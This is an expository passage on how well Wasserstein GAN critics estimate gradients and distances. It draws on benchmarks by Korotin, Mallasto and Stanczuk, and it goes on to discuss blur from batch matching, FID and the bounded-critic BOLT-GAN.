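The benchmark has two families of problems. In the first, the real data are uniform in a cube with 2 to 128 dimensions, and $u$ has between 4 and 256 cones with random tips. In the second, the "real" data are pictures from GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA faces, with slight noise added so that their distribution has a density. The tips are images of random noise, so each generated image blends a picture with one of these tips.

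### Direction

Korotin and colleagues trained each type of critic on these pairs and measured its gradient at 8,192 generated samples. Their main score is a cosine. Because the correct gradient always has length 1, it reduces to

$$\cos = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle \nabla f(x), \nabla u(x)\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}}.$$

The cosine score is 1 if the critic's gradient is a fixed positive multiple of the correct one, and close to 0 if the directions are random. Uneven lengths also lower it. If every gradient points in the correct direction but half have length 1 and half have length 3, the score is 0.89.

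| Dimensions | Cones | Gradient penalty | One-sided penalty | Spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

The number of dimensions has little effect on the penalized critics' scores. The shape of the surface matters much more, and going from 4 cones to 256 lowers their scores by between a quarter and two-fifths. The table omits the two-dimensional case, where rounding errors near the tips of the cones lower the scores even of critics whose surfaces look right.

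Spectral normalization did about as badly as weight clipping, which scored 0.36 with 4 cones and 0.11 with 256 in 128 dimensions. Critics with orthonormal weight matrices and sorting activations did about as well as the gradient penalty. This is consistent with Anil and colleagues' explanation that critics with ordinary activations and strictly limited weights cannot approximate a curved 1-Lipschitz surface.

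The image problems were easier than some of the 128-dimensional ones. Korotin and colleagues suspect this is because images concentrate near a small, low-dimensional part of the space. The next table gives the cosines, with the number of cones in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (1) | CIFAR-10 (16) | CelebA (1) | CelebA (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
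| Gradient penalty | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| One-sided penalty | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Exact matching of batches | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Mover network | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The mover network learns to move generated samples to real ones, and the direction of each move serves as the gradient. The method is accurate but awkward to use in a GAN, because the generator would have to train against two competing networks.

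A cosine of 0.9 on images is a good result, though the one-cone problems inflate it somewhat. All the generated images there are blends with the same noise image, so much of the correct direction, away from that image, is common to all of them. A critic that learned only this shared part would already score well above zero. The experiments also have only one run per setting, and training lasted 40,000 steps for the penalties in the cube but 5,000 for clipping and spectral normalization. This difference is less worrying because Korotin and colleagues trained each method until its cosine stopped improving.

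### Steepness

The second score is the mean squared difference between the critic's gradient and the correct one. A flat critic would score 1. On CelebA with one cone, the critic trained with the gradient penalty scored 7.69, far worse than a flat critic, even though its gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one.

The cosine and the squared difference are consistent with gradients that point in the right direction but are too long. If their root-mean-square length is $s$, the squared difference is $s^2 - 2s\cos + 1$, which gives $s\approx 3.7$ for the penalized critic. Its estimate of the Wasserstein-1 distance was too large by nearly the same factor, 212 when the true value was 58. On CIFAR-10 with one cone, $s$ is about 2.2, and the estimate was 66 when the true value was 30.

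Congested transport predicts slopes above 1 for a penalized critic, so the sign of the error is expected. Scaling all the gradients by the same factor of 3.7 would hardly affect a generator trained with Adam. The spectrally normalized critic's error is harder to justify, because spectral normalization is supposed to cap the slope at 1. On CelebA with one cone, its squared difference was 55.5, which implies a typical slope of 7.7, probably because the common version of the method does not strictly limit convolutional layers.

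Korotin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance in high dimensions, but that many of them give a usable gradient. Only the second finding matters for training a generator, because the generator's update does not use the value of the critic's loss.

### Estimating a distance from batches

*Wasserstein GAN* trains the critic for several steps before each generator step, so it treats the critic's loss as an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant that depends on how the Lipschitz constraint is enforced. In the paper's experiments with three architectures, this estimate fell as the generated images improved, while the original GAN's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed constant or rose.

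Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, checked critics' estimates of the Wasserstein-1 distance against exact solutions. For two batches of 64 images, a standard solver can find the matching with the smallest average distance, and that average is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the batches. They compared weight clipping and the gradient penalty with the *c-transform*, which needs no limit on the critic's slope.

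In the c-transform the network scores only the samples of one batch, say the generated ones $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Each real sample $y$ then gets the highest score that the distances allow:

$$f(y) = \min_j \big\{f(x_j) + \|x_j-y\|\big\}.$$

A real sample's score can then exceed a generated sample's score by at most the distance between the two samples. This is the relaxed constraint from Zhou and colleagues' parallel-segments example, applied to a batch.

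Mallasto and colleagues divided each dataset into two parts and treated the parts as the two distributions. They trained a critic on 500 pairs of batches, froze it, and compared its estimate with the exact distance on 100 new pairs. They repeated this procedure 20 times. The table gives the average error for a small fully connected critic, counting only underestimates.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
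|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 14.98 | 27.26 | 48.65 |
| Gradient penalty | 14.89 | 27.14 | 48.00 |
| c-transform | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.84 |

The errors of clipping and the gradient penalty are about as large as the distances themselves, so these critics estimated a distance of roughly zero. This is less serious than it looks if the data were split at random. Both parts of a dataset such as CIFAR-10 then come from the same distribution, and their batches differ only because 64 images are a small sample. An estimate near zero is wrong for the batches but close to the true distance between the distributions.

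A second test trained the critics on two fixed sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images whose exact distance is 24.78. After 500 steps on the full sets, the estimate was 24.77 with the c-transform and 11.10 with the gradient penalty. With training batches of 64 images, the gradient penalty's estimate dropped to 3.59. Mallasto and colleagues note that the penalized critic had not entirely converged after 15,000 steps.

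Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, trained the penalized critic far longer, for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 from two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The exact Wasserstein distance between the sets is 41.21. To correct for critics that were too steep, they divided the score gap by the steepest slope they found. The resulting estimate was about a tenth of the true distance across a range of penalty weights, batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

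Both sets are again CIFAR-10 images, so the same objection applies. Most of the 41.21 comes from differences between individual pictures, which a critic would have to memorize. The objection doesn't apply to the second experiment, a GAN trained on eight Gaussian clusters in a plane, where 1,000 samples are enough to measure the distance well. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the normalized loss.

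Korotin and colleagues' penalized critics overestimated the distance by a factor of two to four, whereas Stanczuk and colleagues' critic underestimated it. These results are compatible. A smooth critic can capture how Korotin's pairs differ, and most of the overestimate came from the critics being too steep. Stanczuk and colleagues divided out the steepness, but their critic had not learned the differences between individual images.

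### Too few samples, by a wide margin

Even an exact solver gives a poor estimate of the distance, because the batches are unrepresentative. For data of dimension $d$, the expected error of the batch distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the batch size. Stanczuk and colleagues cite estimates that CIFAR-10 and CelebA have an intrinsic dimension of around 20. At $d=20$, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes $10^{20}$ times as many samples.

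In one test, pairs of batches were drawn from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, so the true distance was zero. With 10,000 samples per batch, the measured distance was still far from zero. Extrapolating the trend gives an estimate of over $10^{20}$ samples to reduce the error to 0.1.

The exact-matching row in the image table shows the effect on the gradient. Korotin and colleagues matched batches of 4,096 samples exactly and differentiated the resulting distance. In the cube with 4 cones, the cosine was 0.86 in 2 dimensions, 0.18 in 16 and −0.28 in 64. A negative value means that the samples would on average move away from their targets. This is probably because a sample's partner in a batch is nearly arbitrary in many dimensions, and pulling samples towards arbitrary real ones pulls them on average towards the middle of the data.

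### Why exact matching blurs images

Suppose there are ten real images, each at distance 1 from all the others, and that training compares one generated image with one real image at a time. A perfect generator outputs each of the ten with equal probability. Its image differs from the real one drawn nine times out of ten, so the average distance is 0.9. A generator that always outputs the average of the ten images is about 0.67 from every one of them. The batch loss is therefore lower for the average image, although the true Wasserstein-1 distance is 0 for the perfect generator and 0.67 for the one that outputs the average.

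The gradient, which has length 1, pulls a generated image toward the real image it is paired with in the batch, and this pairing changes from batch to batch. The generated image settles where these pulls cancel, at the *geometric median* of its partners, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For photographs of faces, that point is a blurred face.

Larger batches give each generated image a closer partner, but the effect persists. With batches of CelebA faces, Stanczuk and colleagues measured an average distance of 47.91 between real batches and a batch that repeated the mean face. The distance was 39.44 for a batch of *k-medians* centres, the geometric medians of $k$ clusters of faces. Both were closer to the real batches than another batch of real faces was. For standard Gaussian data in more than about 15 dimensions, a batch that repeated the mean was closer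 to a real batch than a fresh sample was. Two random points from a $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, while each is only about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, and matching within a batch cannot make up the difference when $d$ is large.

Stanczuk and colleagues also prove that, among all distributions concentrated on $k$ points, the one on the k-medians centres is nearest to the data. Their proof compares the $k$ points with the full dataset, and they leave open whether the result extends to the batches used in training.

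Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that the gradient of the Wasserstein distance computed from a batch is biased, and that minimizing this distance can lead to the wrong model. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time and a model coin is compared with batches of five flips. The loss is the average gap between the model's probability of heads and the fraction of heads in the batch. It is smallest when the model's probability is 20%, the median of that fraction, instead of the true 30%.

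### What the generators produced

Mallasto and colleagues trained complete GANs on CelebA for 50,000 generator steps, with five critic steps per generator step. The c-transform closely matched the exact distance between batches but produced blurry faces that looked like averages of clusters. The gradient penalty produced the best pictures, although it estimated the distance badly. Weight clipping did not converge to anything meaningful. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison at higher resolution, with an architecture based on StyleGAN, and got the same result. In their run, the penalized critic's loss did not fall as the faces improved, contrary to what *Wasserstein GAN* had reported for its own critics.

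The c-transform accurately estimates the distance between two batches, but its gradients are poor for the full distributions. Korotin and colleagues tested those gradients in their benchmark, where the c-transform scored 0.43 and 0.14 on the two CelebA problems, against 0.96 and 0.92 for the gradient penalty, and below zero in the cube from 32 dimensions up. The method limits the differences between the critic's scores for samples in a batch, but not the slope of the network. In the parallel segments example, such a limit allowed a correct distance with a useless gradient. The blurrier faces therefore came from the method with the worse gradients, so they are not good evidence that a critic that estimates the distance more accurately trains a worse generator, although the title of Stanczuk and colleagues' paper encourages that reading.

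Stanczuk and colleagues also argue that the pixel-by-pixel distance underlying the Wasserstein distance is itself unsuited to images. They show ImageNet examples in which a slightly altered copy of a picture is farther from the original than an entirely different picture is. They then tried to rule out small batches and the critic as causes of poor images. The Sinkhorn divergence needs far fewer samples when its smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ is 100, and two batches of 500 samples from the 20-dimensional Gaussian already had a divergence near zero. They also dropped the critic and trained the generator directly on the exact divergence between batches. For every $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 100, the generated faces were blurry and lacked variety.

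This is decent evidence that sampling error in the distance is not the only problem. It cannot show that the Wasserstein distance is minimized by the wrong distribution, since the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whatever metric is used to compare images. With unlimited samples and a generator able to match the data, a blurred average would therefore never be optimal. The pixel distance can matter only because batches are finite, because the generator cannot match the data, or because it affects the path that training takes.

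### Image scores

Most comparisons of GANs skip the critic and score the pictures, usually by FID, which compares an image classifier's features on real and generated images. With means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ for those features, the score is

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

the squared distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. With a single feature, means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 would give $1+(2-1)^2=2$. Blur and missing variety both raise the score, and so does anything else that shifts the features.

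In the CIFAR-10 runs of Zhou and colleagues, the Wasserstein loss had the best theoretical support but did worst by this measure, scoring 18.35 against 15.90 for least squares. Either the exact critic's gradient poorly predicts how a trained critic behaves, or gradients that grow with distance help little once Adam has rescaled the updates.

Those runs all used the Lipschitz penalty. Stanczuk and colleagues tested the Lipschitz constraint separately on the eight Gaussian clusters. They built a fully connected critic from Anil and colleagues' layers so that its slope could not exceed 1, and compared it with ordinary fully connected networks for both the Wasserstein and the original GAN loss. The constrained critic improved the result with both losses, even though a 1-Lipschitz function has no theoretical connection to the divergence of the original GAN.

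Tuning can hide a difference of two or three FID points between losses, so gaps of that size, including Zhou's, are limited evidence that one loss is better. In a large 2017 comparison of GAN losses, Lucic and colleagues found that GANs are very sensitive to their settings and that no loss was consistently best. With the right settings, the original GAN performed about as well as the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. Stanczuk and colleagues infer that the gradient penalty's early success may have come from a well-chosen configuration.

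### A bounded critic that does better

Diffusion models have since improved on the best GAN images, and Shirvani describes them as the foundation of many current text-to-image systems. Work on GAN losses continues all the same. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, start from the smallest error rate that any classifier could achieve in telling real samples from generated ones. Their discriminator $h$ gives scores between 0 and 1 and, with equal numbers of real and generated samples, maximizes

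$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_r}[h(y)] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}[h(x)].$$

Without a further constraint, the best $h$ is 1 where real samples are more common than generated ones and 0 where they are less common, so it is flat on either side of an abrupt jump. Training with this $h$ was reportedly unstable, so BOLT-GAN caps its Lipschitz constant at 1.

With the same architecture, optimizer settings and gradient penalty, BOLT-GAN reached an FID of 44.2 on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs, while a Wasserstein GAN reached 60.0. On bedroom photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, BOLT-GAN scored 28.4 and the Wasserstein GAN 102.5. These scores come from a short training run, and the CIFAR-10 scores are much worse than the 18.35 that Zhou and colleagues got with a Wasserstein loss after 200,000 iterations. They therefore show which GAN learns faster, but not which one ends up better.

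This result seems at odds with the theory of informative gradients. A critic with slope at most 1 and scores between 0 and 1 can reach both extremes when a real and a generated sample are more than 1 unit apart, and CIFAR-10 images can be up to 111 units apart. Like a least-squares critic that has reached its targets, an exact critic of this kind could be flat at the generated samples or slope the wrong way. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues prove that their objective and the Wasserstein-1 distance reach zero together on a bounded domain, but the bounds linking them loosen in proportion to the domain's diameter.

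Korotin and colleagues' standard image critic originally ended in a function that squeezed its scores between −1 and 1. With this function, the critic learned nothing useful on the transport problems, and the cosines between its gradient and the correct one were near 0, so they removed the function. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues, by contrast, got better pictures with a bounded output. The two studies used different losses and data, and neither measured what the other did. Both results could hold if, as the neural tangent kernel account has it, a trained network determines the slopes that its loss leaves unconstrained, and does so tolerably well for real photographs. The pictures may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the gradient's direction. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues analyse how the squeezing function scales the generator's gradient, but that affects its length rather than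 its direction.

Other recent designs have changed the loss, the penalty and the networks together. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues describe R3GAN, the system from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, as combining a loss on pairs of real and generated scores, zero-centred penalties at both real and generated samples, and a new architecture. They attribute other recent gains mainly to architectures and training procedures.

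Korotin and colleagues observed in 2022 that researchers usually judge a critic by the images its GAN generates. Their benchmark can test the critic separately from the images, but it covers only methods that estimate the Wasserstein distance. It includes neither zero-centred penalties nor paired losses, so it provides no cosine similarity for R3GAN, which combines them.
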